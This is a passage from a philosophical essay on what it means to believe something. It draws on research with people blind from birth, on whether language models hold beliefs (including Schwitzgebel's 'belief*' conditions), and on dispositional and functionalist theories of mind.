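The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke supposed that a blind man could learn the words "marigolds are yellow" but might think "yellow" named their texture. On that view, the woman who knows that bananas are yellow would have the correct words but a misunderstood or missing belief.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman tested such suppositions in *Language and Experience* (1985), a study of how blind children learn to talk. Their best-known subject, Kelli, was blind from birth. At four she knew that physical objects have colours and ideas do not, and that people can find out an object's colour only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green, but she could have simply remembered these as sentences.

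Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has since tried to separate remembered facts from inferences. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults, with 35 more sighted people online for some comparisons. In the main task, participants sorted cards bearing the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. If blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should do best on colour, which is the easiest to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with a word or two, while their descriptions of shapes were long and varied from person to person.

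The result was the opposite. The researchers compared how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, while the blind group's piles showed no such clusters.

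Blind participants seem to have inferred what an animal looks like from what sort of animal it is. Asked to pick the odd one out by shape from a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, which lacks the long neck and legs of the other two. Among blind participants, 63% chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. In another task, half of the blind participants said a hippo has fur, and 45% said a rhino does, while nearly all the sighted participants said "skin".

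These mistakes are better evidence of belief than many correct answers would be. The participants probably hadn't been told that hippos are furry, but inferred it from the fact that hippos are mammals. Someone who made that inference would be surprised to touch a hippo and feel bare skin. Some participants may have been guessing, since they had to choose between scales, feathers, skin and fur, but 90% chose feathers for pigeons, so they weren't choosing at random.

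A further study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), dealt only with colour. Across two of its experiments, participants named the colours of 54 objects, and blind people were less likely than sighted people to say "yellow" for a banana. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, reports that only half of the blind participants in the earlier work called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all of the sighted participants did. So the woman in the example knows something that many blind people do not.

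Participants also judged how likely two objects of one type were to have the same colour. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. A banana's colour depends on the kind of plant and a stop sign's on its function, whereas a car's depends on the buyer's taste. The groups also made similar judgements about objects the researchers had invented, such as a spiky green gem and a triangular yellow gadget. Nobody could have told the participants how the colours of invented objects vary, so they must have inferred their answers.

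Hauptman and colleagues tested a different inference, about how many colours an object is likely to have. Nineteen blind and 59 sighted adults gave estimates for 60 manufactured objects, in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. The researchers correlated each blind participant's estimates with the average estimates of 40 of the sighted participants. The mean correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.72 for the other 19 sighted participants. Both groups gave higher estimates for objects whose makers would want them to be colourful. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention", while a sighted participant cited the books at home.

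Locke therefore seems to have been wrong about understanding and partly right about facts. Blind people share the general principles but often lack the particular sentences, which he thought would be the easy part. There is also evidence that the sentences they do have play a smaller role in their thinking. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, a 2025 paper, describes an earlier experiment by Andrew Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Sperber's distinction fits this result. They might hold "bananas are yellow" because sighted people say it, while "things of one natural kind tend to share a colour" enters their thinking unprompted.

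### What a blind person expects of yellow

The blind woman can check a banana's ripeness by touch, but a yellow raincoat feels and smells exactly like a navy one, so with the coat she has to anticipate other things. She expects drivers to notice her sooner in the yellow coat when she walks home along an unlit road, and to give her more room. She expects a shop assistant to hand her the same coat if she asks for "the yellow one". *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, points out that colour also affects how people judge one another's preferences and personalities, and gives the example of a blind person matching a shirt to trousers. The woman may expect a remark if she wears the yellow coat to a funeral.

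Most of these experiences are of other people's behaviour, and so is the good mark the student expects. But a large part of being yellow is looking a certain way to people who can see, whereas a hot plate would be hot whatever anyone thought of it. She expects drivers to see the coat because of its colour, while the student expects a good mark because of his answer.

If everyone agreed to call yellow things "blue", she would ask the shop for a "blue" coat and still expect drivers to notice it as early as before, because her expectation depends on how the coat looks to drivers, not on what they call it. To separate beliefs about heat from beliefs about the teacher, we held fixed what other people say or approve. For colour we should hold fixed only what they say, since also holding fixed what they see would remove most of the subject.

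A woman blind from birth still cannot anticipate how yellow looks. If that look were the only content of "bananas are yellow", she would understand very little of the sentence. But sighted people cannot anticipate how ultraviolet markings on flowers look to bees, and few would say that a botanist has no beliefs about those markings.

### Language models and the senses

A language model trained only on text has learned about colour from words, as she has, but it has never felt a soft banana or heard a shop assistant's voice. Hauptman and colleagues gave their task to a text-only version of GPT-4 (first released in 2023). Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of individual blind and sighted participants, and it too assigned more colours to the fairy tale book than to the manual. But its figure for scrapbooking tape was far too high. Asked to justify its answer about instruction manuals,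 it used the phrase "Most I've seen", though it had seen none. That phrase is verbal behaviour, copied from people who explain their answers by their experience. The estimate itself may have a better basis, but the researchers leave open whether the model had learned why makers use colour or had only absorbed enough descriptions to imitate people who know.

In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues published a broader comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour*, titled *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They took about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had rated on many scales, and asked several language models for the same ratings. Some scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting the thing is. Others measured how far people experience it through senses such as sight, touch and smell, or through actions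 of the hand, foot or mouth. The models' ratings were most like people's on the scales unrelated to the body, less so on the sensory scales and least on the scales for bodily action. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the scales related to vision, although they may have differed from the text-only models in other ways.

So people's writing does not fully convey something about smelling and kicking, at least to the models of that period. It is less clear that this bears on belief. The task is to rate how strongly a word is associated with the foot, and a model could get this wrong while correctly predicting that a kicked ball will roll. People blind from birth might also rate "sunset" differently from sighted people without having fewer beliefs about when the sun goes down. People can even learn some associations that seem to belong to the senses through language.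 Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age share the common impression that red is heavier than yellow, though more weakly than sighted people.

### Deferring to an expert and repeating one

If Putnam can have beliefs about elms by deferring to botanists, perhaps a chatbot can have beliefs about heat by deferring to physicists. Millière and Buckner review a debate about the first step, whether a model's words refer to anything. The debate starts from Saul Kripke's theory of names. On this theory, someone who has picked up the name "Feynman" in conversation can refer to Feynman even if he knows only that Feynman was a physicist, because a chain of speakers leads back to the people who named him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts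 as part of the linguistic community.

Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did, and it is doubtful that a model intends anything. Steffen Koch answers that a model's design can substitute for this intention, since developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass on a name's reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to a technology for passing on human writing, so that the output inherits the writing's meaning. They admit that this account has difficulty with names a model coins for something it has just made, such as part of a picture composed of typed characters, because no earlier writer gave those names their meaning.

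Even if one of these replies succeeds, it shows only that the chatbot's sentence has the right meaning, which is all Burge's argument showed about the student's. On Pepp's view, the look-up machine's stored replies could also be about elms, but that would be no reason to say that the machine believes them. Deference like that of Burge's patient requires more than a sentence with the right meaning. He drops his claim when the doctor corrects him because doctors know about arthritis, and he would presumably not have dropped it if someone without medical knowledge had corrected him.

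A small change to the classroom example would distinguish a student who defers to the teacher from one who only repeats her words. Suppose she announces that the answer key for next week's quiz misprints "radiant heat" as "heat conduction", but that she must mark by the key. A student who had accepted "heat conduction" on her authority now stops believing it, whatever he writes in the quiz. A student who only wanted the mark has no belief to revise, and he keeps giving the phrase, even at home when his younger brother asks why the radiator warms the room.

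Pretraining alone does little to make a language model favor experts, because the model has to predict what cranks write as well as what physicists write. It can do this better if it represents what kind of source a text comes from. In Sperber's terms, such a model would have many representations of the form "John said that the Earth is flat" and nothing to mark any of the reported claims as true. Posttraining might add this, since people then reward accurate answers, which agree more often with the physicist. Experiments would be needed to tell whether it does so in a given chatbot.

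A simple experiment could test whether a chatbot defers to reliable sources. The experimenter gives it two conflicting passages about an invented alloy, one attributed to a materials laboratory and the other to an anonymous forum, and asks how hot the far end of a rod of the alloy will get. The experimenter then swaps the attributions and asks again in a new conversation. A chatbot that defers will change its answer with the source, while one that repeats the longer or more fluent passage will give the same answer both times. A chatbot that defers will also change its answer if it learns that the laboratory has retracted its figures, and it should keep its answer when a user disagrees insistently but offers no evidence. A chatbot that did all this would be in about the same position as Lisa with her teacher's sentence about suns, accepting a sentence because of who vouches for it and drawing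 what consequences it could.

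## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A student who has accepted "heat conduction" on his teacher's authority will defend it against a classmate and drop it if the teacher retracts it. The anticipation test doesn't take these tendencies into account, but the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle would have. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he writes that a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin tells himself and other people that it is, agrees with anyone who says so, objects when anyone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. The skater also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. In Ryle's view, believing that the ice is thin consists of having these tendencies, with no separate belief hidden behind them.

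Shuddering and imagining accidents are partly matters of what the skater feels. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel therefore counts Ryle as the first, if wavering, supporter of his view. Philosophers usually remember Ryle as a behaviourist who wanted to replace talk about minds with talk about outward behaviour.

Schwitzgebel holds that each belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it. A person has the belief if she fits its stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. No single disposition is sufficient, and none is necessary, just as a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Character traits work the same way. A hot-tempered man gets angry at small provocations and is slow to calm down, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting this pattern well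 enough.

Suppose Hanna believes that the ice on the village pond is dangerously thin. If a neighbour asks, she says it won't hold him. She keeps her son off the pond and takes the long way round to the shop. If she needed water for a horse, she would go to this pond first, because the ice would be easy to break. She infers that the delivery van can't take its usual short cut and that the night was milder than the forecast. She feels uneasy when a dog runs out onto the ice, and she would be astonished if a tractor drove across it safely. Schwitzgebel classes such dispositions as behavioural (to speak and act), cognitive (to draw conclusions or form new desires) or phenomenal (to have conscious experiences, such as astonishment).

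The anticipation test treats one part of this pattern as decisive, namely what Hanna expects to happen on the pond. Her astonishment at the tractor matters because it reveals that expectation. Schwitzgebel also gives surprise considerable weight. He finds it hard, though not impossible, to imagine someone who fully believes there is beer in his fridge but feels no surprise on finding none. But he would weigh a missing expectation against everything else the person is disposed to say, do, infer and feel.

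### Removing one strand at a time

If Hanna says nothing when her neighbour asks about the ice, this may not count against her belief. She may have lost her voice, or she may dislike him and hope that he falls in. Schwitzgebel calls such a departure from the stereotype excused. Dispositions, like most generalisations, hold only if other things are equal. An empty road on a public holiday doesn't refute the generalisation that traffic in Los Angeles slows at about five on weekdays. An excused departure is usually confined to special circumstances, so Hanna would speak up if her voice came back. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can turn this into an exact rule.

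Suppose Hanna says the ice is thin and feels sure of it, but strolls out onto it for no reason. Schwitzgebel expects people's intuitions about what she believes to be unclear or to differ, because she can act on the belief and nothing excuses her failure to do so. Physical incapacity would have excused her. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have thoughts and hopes about the weather but cannot act on them in any way, and Schwitzgebel counts them as believers.

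If someone remembers a sentence but doesn't draw the expected inferences from it, whether we should say they believe it may depend on why somebody is asking. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a schoolgirl has read and remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620. She isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans, so she won't conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620. Although her state of mind is the same in both cases, we can say she believes the sentence if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but we probably shouldn't if we want to know what she understands about American history.

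The guessing physics student has even less of the pattern, since he does little more than give the phrase and stick to it. To predict his marks, we might say that he thinks it's heat conduction, but we should not say so when deciding whether to let him repair a boiler. Schwitzgebel sees no further question about what the student really believes once we have described everything he is disposed to say, do, infer and feel. Yudkowsky's flat denial that the student has a belief is therefore reasonable for one purpose, and wrong only if he means it to hold for every purpose.

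The blind woman fits the pattern much better. She can't picture a yellow banana, but inability is a standard excuse for lacking a disposition, and she has most of the others.

### Neither believing nor disbelieving

Schwitzgebel thinks neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is right when a person fits much of the stereotype for a belief but also departs from much of it. He calls these in-between cases. Ellen, for example, studied Spanish for four years and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. If the word came to mind during a discussion of the rule, she would withdraw her agreement, but it usually doesn't.

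Schwitzgebel's other main example is Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. But she is afraid when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and when he says he hasn't been smoking, she can tell he is lying. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is busy at work and not thinking about Adam.

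A credence doesn't capture this. If Geraldine had a credence of 0.6 that Adam smokes, she would be hesitant both at lunch and at two in the morning. But she is confident at lunch that he doesn't and confident at night that he does. A critic who insists that her fear at night reveals what she believes underneath, and that she is deceiving herself at lunch, would have to explain why her fear should outweigh her sincere denials. He might answer that fear is a better guide to what she will do, but that depends on the situation, because her denials predict how she will defend Adam to her husband.

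### Surprise that requires belief

The American philosopher Donald Davidson also tied belief to surprise, but his argument implies that dogs and infants have no beliefs, which few supporters of the anticipation test would accept. In the main example of his essay "Rational Animals" (1982), retold on the website Notes from the Wired, a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, checks, and finds the pocket empty. He is surprised, which he wouldn't have been without a belief about a coin. Davidson argued that to be surprised, the man must be aware that what he found differs from what he believed. This awareness is a belief about a belief, so he needs the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false. Davidson held that anyone who has beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise, and that having the concept of belief requires language, which dogs and infants lack.

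Most people find this conclusion hard to accept, and the argument depends on a demanding sense of "surprise". In 1985, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung backwards and seemed to pass through a solid box. The infants looked longer at this than at a screen that stopped when it reached the box. They apparently expected the screen to stop, but they need not have thought, "I was mistaken about the screen." Davidson could reply that this is only a reaction to something unusual, but the anticipation test requires only an expectation that fails and then changes. On Schwitzgebel's account, such an expectation gives the infant at least part of the pattern of belief.

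A language model's surprisal is a weaker notion than the infants' surprise or Davidson's, because we can calculate it whether or not the model uses it. A chatbot that revises its temperature estimate when a thermometer reading contradicts it has something like the infants' surprise. To have Davidson's, it would also have to treat its earlier estimate as mistaken, and writing "I was wrong" may not show this, since it could be mere verbal behaviour.

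### Dread without belief

A person may also anticipate something without believing in it. Suppose a sceptic spends a night alone in a house that is supposed to be haunted. She would bet $1,000 against $1 that no ghost will appear. But when the stairs creak in the night, she lies rigid, vividly anticipating a hand on her shoulder. If anticipation were enough for belief, she would believe in ghosts while she lay there.

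Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2007) discusses a glass walkway that opened in March 2007, extending 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon and 4,000 feet above its floor. A reporter saw one visitor clutching the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to go near the transparent middle. Gendler argues that people who do walk out to the middle wholeheartedly believe the glass will hold, since nobody would step onto it with the slightest doubt. But they also have what she calls an alief, a more primitive state in which an appearance directly triggers feelings and movements. The glass floor looks like the edge of a cliff, so they feel afraid and their muscles tense to pull them back.

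Gendler rejects other explanations. The visitors aren't deceiving themselves, because they readily say that the walkway is safe. They haven't forgotten this either. Gendler herself once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home, and while explaining this to him she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in. A man at a horror film may shriek when a green slime oozes towards the camera, but he doesn't leave the cinema thinking he was lucky that it stayed on the screen, so doubt doesn't explain these cases either.

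This last observation gives Yudkowsky a reply. People who expect the glass to break should be astonished when it holds, and the visitors are not. The sceptic may be relieved at breakfast, but she isn't astonished that no ghost came. The probabilistic version of the test depends on the probability she gives to a hand on her shoulder, and her bet suggests that this probability was tiny all night, however vividly she imagined the hand.

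The reply works, but it weakens the claim that anticipation alone identifies a belief. Yudkowsky wants unspoken expectations to count, such as those of people who open their garage doors without ever thinking about dragons. An observer can detect these only from what people do and feel. The sceptic's rigid body is the same kind of evidence, and it counts towards her expecting a ghost. To discount it, we have to point to her bet, her considered opinion and her lack of astonishment in the morning. That means weighing parts of the pattern against one another, as Schwitzgebel recommends.

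Gendler denies that her cases are in-between beliefs in Schwitzgebel's sense. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) discusses a harder case, in which a person sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel distinguishes what she judges when she considers the question from her standing belief, which he classes as in-between. His account can treat this case differently from the visitor's, because the visitor's fear is easy to excuse when it is confined to a few situations, such as standing on glass floors. The other person's reactions may affect whom she hires, whom she interrupts and whose good answers surprise her, which is too much of the pattern to excuse.

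### Why architecture might not matter

Schwitzgebel's article *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (*Studia Semiotyczne*, 2026) defends the general idea behind his account. Superficialism about belief is the view that whether someone believes something depends only on surface facts, not on the deeper machinery that produces them. A behaviourist counts only actual and potential behaviour as the surface. On that view, a solid balsa-wood figure would find plaid dungarees hideous if it would always act and react like someone who does, and the look-up machine could have beliefs too. Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experiences and dispositions to draw conclusions as part of the surface, but not brain states or the low-level organisation of the mind.

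He first argues for this with imagined cases. Suppose an alien whose internal organisation is completely different from ours sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If a creature had the same internal organisation as us but none of these tendencies, we would say that it lacked this belief.

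Schwitzgebel's second argument is practical. Suppose we said that only people with our own internal organisation "believe" things, and that others who act, think and feel just as we do but are organised differently "schmelieve" them. If Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous and Jordan schmelieves it, neither wants a pair for her birthday, and we would soon want a word for what they have in common. We would also need that word for new acquaintances, whose internal organisation we don't know. He thinks "believe" had this more useful meaning all along, or should have.

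Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum objected in 2018 that this is unscientific. They think a science of belief should describe the mental structures that produce the dispositions, and they propose that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, which people acquire, store and change in lawlike ways. Their view better explains why Hanna's tendencies occur together. If she stores one representation of the thin ice and uses it when she talks, plans and worries, that representation leads her both to warn her neighbour and to keep her son off the pond.

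Schwitzgebel replies that he does not object to research on these structures, but that it produces a science of humans, or of mammals. An account of belief in general should also apply to aliens and future AI systems, and excluding them just because they are built differently would cut the inquiry short. Psychologists study extraversion as a pattern of dispositions, and nobody calls them unscientific for not defining it by its basis in the brain. He adds that the picture of stored beliefs creates false puzzles, such as how many beliefs a person has. For example, if Hanna thinks the ice is less than three centimetres thick, the picture raises the question of whether she must also store separate beliefs that it is less than four and less than five. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he complains that representationalists mistake a "cartoon sketch of the mind" for the real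 thing.

This is a good reply to the claim that beliefs must have a particular internal structure. It doesn't explain why the dispositions occur together, but Schwitzgebel can leave that to psychologists, who might find one explanation for humans and another for the alien.

### Does a believer have to be conscious?

Suppose someone avoids plaid dungarees and calls them hideous, but whenever she sees a pair, she secretly feels delight or hears only the sound of a trumpet. Schwitzgebel thinks we would be reluctant to say she believes they are hideous, because we want to know what our friends privately think and feel as well as what they will do. He concludes that an entity with no conscious experience would be at best a borderline believer, because it would fit one important part of the stereotype, behavior, but depart sharply from another, experience.

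The example supports Schwitzgebel less than it seems to. Secret delight counts against the belief partly because it is typical of the opposite belief, that the dungarees are attractive, and an entity that feels nothing has no such delight. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that people's intuitions probably differ about "zombies", philosophers' term for imaginary beings that behave exactly as we do but have no experience.

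Schwitzgebel excuses the weather watchers' inaction because they are incapable of acting, and a robot that cannot feel might seem to deserve the same excuse. He could answer that experience is more central to belief than action is, and in 2002 he wrote that without their inner lives there would be no reason to regard the weather watchers as believers. But a robot that speaks, plans and draws conclusions gives us other reasons to regard it as a believer. So the case for requiring consciousness depends mainly on how much we care about inner life when we ask what someone believes, which may vary with our purpose. Schwitzgebel says he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural version of superficialism defended on practical grounds.

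Other philosophers tie belief more closely to consciousness by treating it as a disposition to make conscious judgements. Henry Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues that someone can believe something without being disposed to judge it true. This counts against treating the disposition to make conscious judgements as the decisive one, but not against Schwitzgebel's account, which requires no particular disposition.

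### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. Meanwhile, people will want to say what these systems "think" and "know", because it helps to predict what they will do. He therefore proposes a new concept, belief*, which leaves conscious experience out and requires only the right behavioural dispositions, along with cognitive ones that we can describe in terms of behaviour. A language model might believe* a proposition P if it meets five conditions:

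1. When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently outputs P or text with similar content.
2. It frequently does the same when P is relevant to something else it is writing, for example when P supports the answer to another question.
3. It rarely outputs the negation of P, or text that would be an admission of ignorance about P if a human wrote it. It also rarely negates anything that follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
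4. When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply Q, and the truth of Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

Let P be "Heat flows through metal from hotter parts to cooler ones." A chatbot that recites P on request meets the first condition. To meet the second, it should bring up P when a user asks why the handle of her pan burned her. To meet the third, it shouldn't tell her elsewhere that the handle must have made its own heat. To meet the fourth, it should work out that the near side of a metal plate is warmer if she says the plate has stood beside a radiator for an hour. To meet the fifth, it shouldn't abandon P just because she keeps insisting that P is wrong. The guessing student meets the first condition but fails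 the fourth.

The conditions are deliberately imprecise, and Schwitzgebel suggests applying them only as strictly as the purpose requires. In March 2025 he found that the chatbots of the time did not meet them in general. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed cobalt as number 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these slips are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. He thought even the 2025 models were stable enough about widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, to believe* them.

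Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, had already based a test on an early statement of the first condition. They asked models for yes-or-no answers to sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model that accepted the first two counted as coherent if it also accepted the third. Models did this more or less consistently, with no clear trend across them. But a program that said yes to everything would score perfectly on coherence, so the result is informative only alongside the models' accuracy, which the researchers measured separately. They acknowledge that question-answering is a narrow way to look for beliefs. It also leaves out whether a model acts on its answers.

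Schwitzgebel takes a test that psychologists use with children and adapts it for robots. A nursing robot leaves a patient's pills in a drawer, and somebody moves them while it is away. At pill time, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty, asks whether anyone has moved the pills, and starts to search. It is natural to say that the robot believed the pills were in the drawer, which explains why it went there. It also acted as a surprised person would, whether or not it felt anything. Schwitzgebel expects people to stop qualifying "believe" with an asterisk in such cases, until the word has changed its meaning and only philosophers still ask whether the robot really believes.

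### Posłajko's less realist view

Schwitzgebel's article responds to the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, who replies in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* (2026). Posłajko agrees that people have beliefs and that we can truthfully say so, but he doubts that people who share a belief have much else in common. He thinks they are more like valves, which share almost nothing except that they control a flow, than like predators, which share many features besides hunting. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Crispin Wright, someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe or, if he likes cold water, plunge in joyfully. So the belief supports few predictions, except perhaps that he will say the sea is cold.

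This example shows only that a belief predicts little by itself, which is also true of a law of physics without background assumptions. If we also know that the man hates cold water, we can predict quite well that he will stay on the beach. Posłajko's stronger point is that nobody has yet found surprising generalisations about everyone who holds a given belief. He also thinks that ordinary people mistakenly treat beliefs as stored inner causes when they say someone acted "because" she believed something. Schwitzgebel replies that a glass can break because it is fragile, even though fragility is a disposition.

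Posłajko requires more of a robot than Schwitzgebel does before counting it as a believer. He imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robotic vacuum cleaner, which answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses them to pursue goals people have given it. He thinks its web of dispositions may be too thin for it to count as a believer, because it has no plans or motives of its own. He adds that people should consider whether calling robots believers would serve their social and moral aims.

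It isn't clear why believing should require motives of one's own. A severely apathetic patient may want nothing, but he can still believe that it is raining, say so when a nurse asks, and be surprised if she comes in dry. Posłajko could reply that the patient once had motives and might have them again, but those motives have little to do with what he believes about the rain.

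## Belief as an internal state with a causal role

Posłajko thinks that people are wrong to treat beliefs as stored inner causes of their actions. Functionalists mostly agree with the ordinary view. They hold that a state is a belief because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause, whatever it is made of. A Martian with a silicon brain could believe that a pan is hot if it had an internal state with the same typical causes and effects as that belief has in us.

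Functionalism grew partly out of a difficulty for behaviourists, who tried to define a belief by the behaviour it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains that no mental state leads to particular behaviour by itself. A man who believes the sea is cold stays on the beach only if he dislikes cold water, and his dislike keeps him there only if he believes the sea is cold. A definition of either state has to mention the other, so the definitions seem circular.

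The Australian philosopher David Armstrong kept the link between mental states and behaviour but treated the states as inner causes of behaviour. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he described a mental state as primarily "a state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". The American philosopher David Lewis showed how to define such states without circularity in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

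Lewis imagines a detective in the drawing room of a country house, reconstructing a murder for the guests. X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, the detective says. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. None of the guests has heard these three names before, but they all understand them because each name has a role in the story. If the guests then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard filled the roles of X, Y and Z, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

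According to Lewis, "belief" and "desire" get their meanings from common-sense psychology, the collection of platitudes about the mind that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. If scientists find that a certain brain state fills the role those platitudes give to a belief, then the belief is that brain state.

### A small theory of a hot pan

A theory of this kind might contain six sentences:

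1. Light from a pan on a lit burner tends to make a person see the pan there.
2. Seeing it there tends to cause the belief that the handle is hot.
3. That belief tends to cause the expectation that the handle will burn her hand.
4. If she has that expectation and the handle is cold, she tends to look back at the burner.
5. A burn tends to cause the desire to avoid burns.
6. The belief and the desire together tend to make her pick up a cloth.

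To get what philosophers call the theory's Ramsey sentence, after the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, we replace each mental term with a variable and say that something fills the roles. Let w stand for the perception, x for the belief, y for the expectation and z for the desire:

There are states w, x, y and z with the following causes and effects. Light from a pan on a lit burner tends to cause w, w tends to cause x, and x tends to cause y. A cold handle tends to make anyone in y look back at the burner. A burn tends to cause z, and x and z together tend to make a person pick up a cloth.

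This sentence contains no mental words. To believe that the handle is hot is to be in whatever state fills the role of x. The definition is no longer circular, because the sentence defines all four states at once by their relations to one another and to light, burns and cloths. A kitchen robot with a camera and a few switches could satisfy all six clauses, so a serious version would need far more clauses, including some about what else a person infers from the handle being hot.

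Anticipation is the link from x to y. Suppose a cook is in a state that has every other causal link the theory describes. It makes her pick up a cloth and warn her children, but she has no expectation about how the handle will feel and would not be puzzled to find it cold. Lewis allows for an imperfect fit. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, nobody fits his description exactly, but Y is still Peacock because she comes close enough. Lewis admits that this closeness is hard to analyse. He was thinking of errors in the theory, but it seems reasonable to make the same allowance for a person in whom one link is missing. If so, the missing expectation counts against the cook having the belief, but does not settle the matter.

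The missing expectation probably weakens the cook's claim to believe more than the loss of one clause in six would suggest, because without it a cold handle can't correct her. The critic who has argued for twenty years that Wilkinsen is retropositional is in the same position. Her state leads to inferences and quarrels but not to expectations about the novels, so a functionalist can say that she has a belief with a serious defect. The physics student's state plays hardly any of the causal role of a belief, since it was caused by hearing the phrase in class and causes him to write the phrase down.

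The look-up machine seems to have nothing that fills x. Its replies to "Is the handle hot?" and "Should I use a cloth?" are separate entries, and someone could delete one without affecting the other. In a person, the same state underlies both answers.

The theory must allow inputs other than light, because the blind woman cannot see a lit burner but can hear the gas or ask someone. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's definitions remove the mental terms but keep the terms for inputs and outputs. If light were the only permitted input, the theory would exclude both the blind woman and the chatbot. If it also admits what other people say, a typed message should count too, and the question becomes whether anything inside the chatbot has the causal role the theory assigns to x.

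### Stored sentences and isolated states

Lewis does not say what kind of thing fills the role. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that it is a sentence-like token in a language of thought. On his view, a woman believes that the handle is hot if her mind holds a token that means "the handle is hot" and treats it in the way characteristic of belief. Philosophers often say that the token is in her "belief box", meaning that her mind uses it as a premise and acts on it, not that it is in a particular place in her brain. If the same token were in her "desire box", she would want the handle to be hot.

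Because the tokens have parts, Fodor can explain why being able to think one thought comes with being able to think certain others. A person who can think that the pan is hotter than the plate can also think that the plate is hotter than the pan, since both thoughts use the same parts in a different order. Goldstein and Levinstein take two conditions from Fodor that do not mention sentences: an internal representation must help cause behaviour, and reasoning with it must follow the patterns of ordinary psychology. They argue that language models meet both, but leave open whether chatbots have dispositions to act that are stable enough for full beliefs and desires.

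A state can carry information and affect behaviour without being a belief. In "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich gives the rules of grammar as an example. Suppose a speaker has never heard of some rule, but her language system stores it and uses it whenever she talks. She reads an article and comes to believe that if English has this rule, then Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. If she also believed that English has the rule, she would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. She does not draw this conclusion, because the stored rule is available only to her language system.

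Stich held that beliefs differ from such states in two ways: people can usually become conscious of their beliefs, and beliefs combine with almost any other belief to yield conclusions. The physics student can bring his phrase to mind whenever he likes but draws no conclusions from it, so it has only the first feature.

### Representing something without believing it

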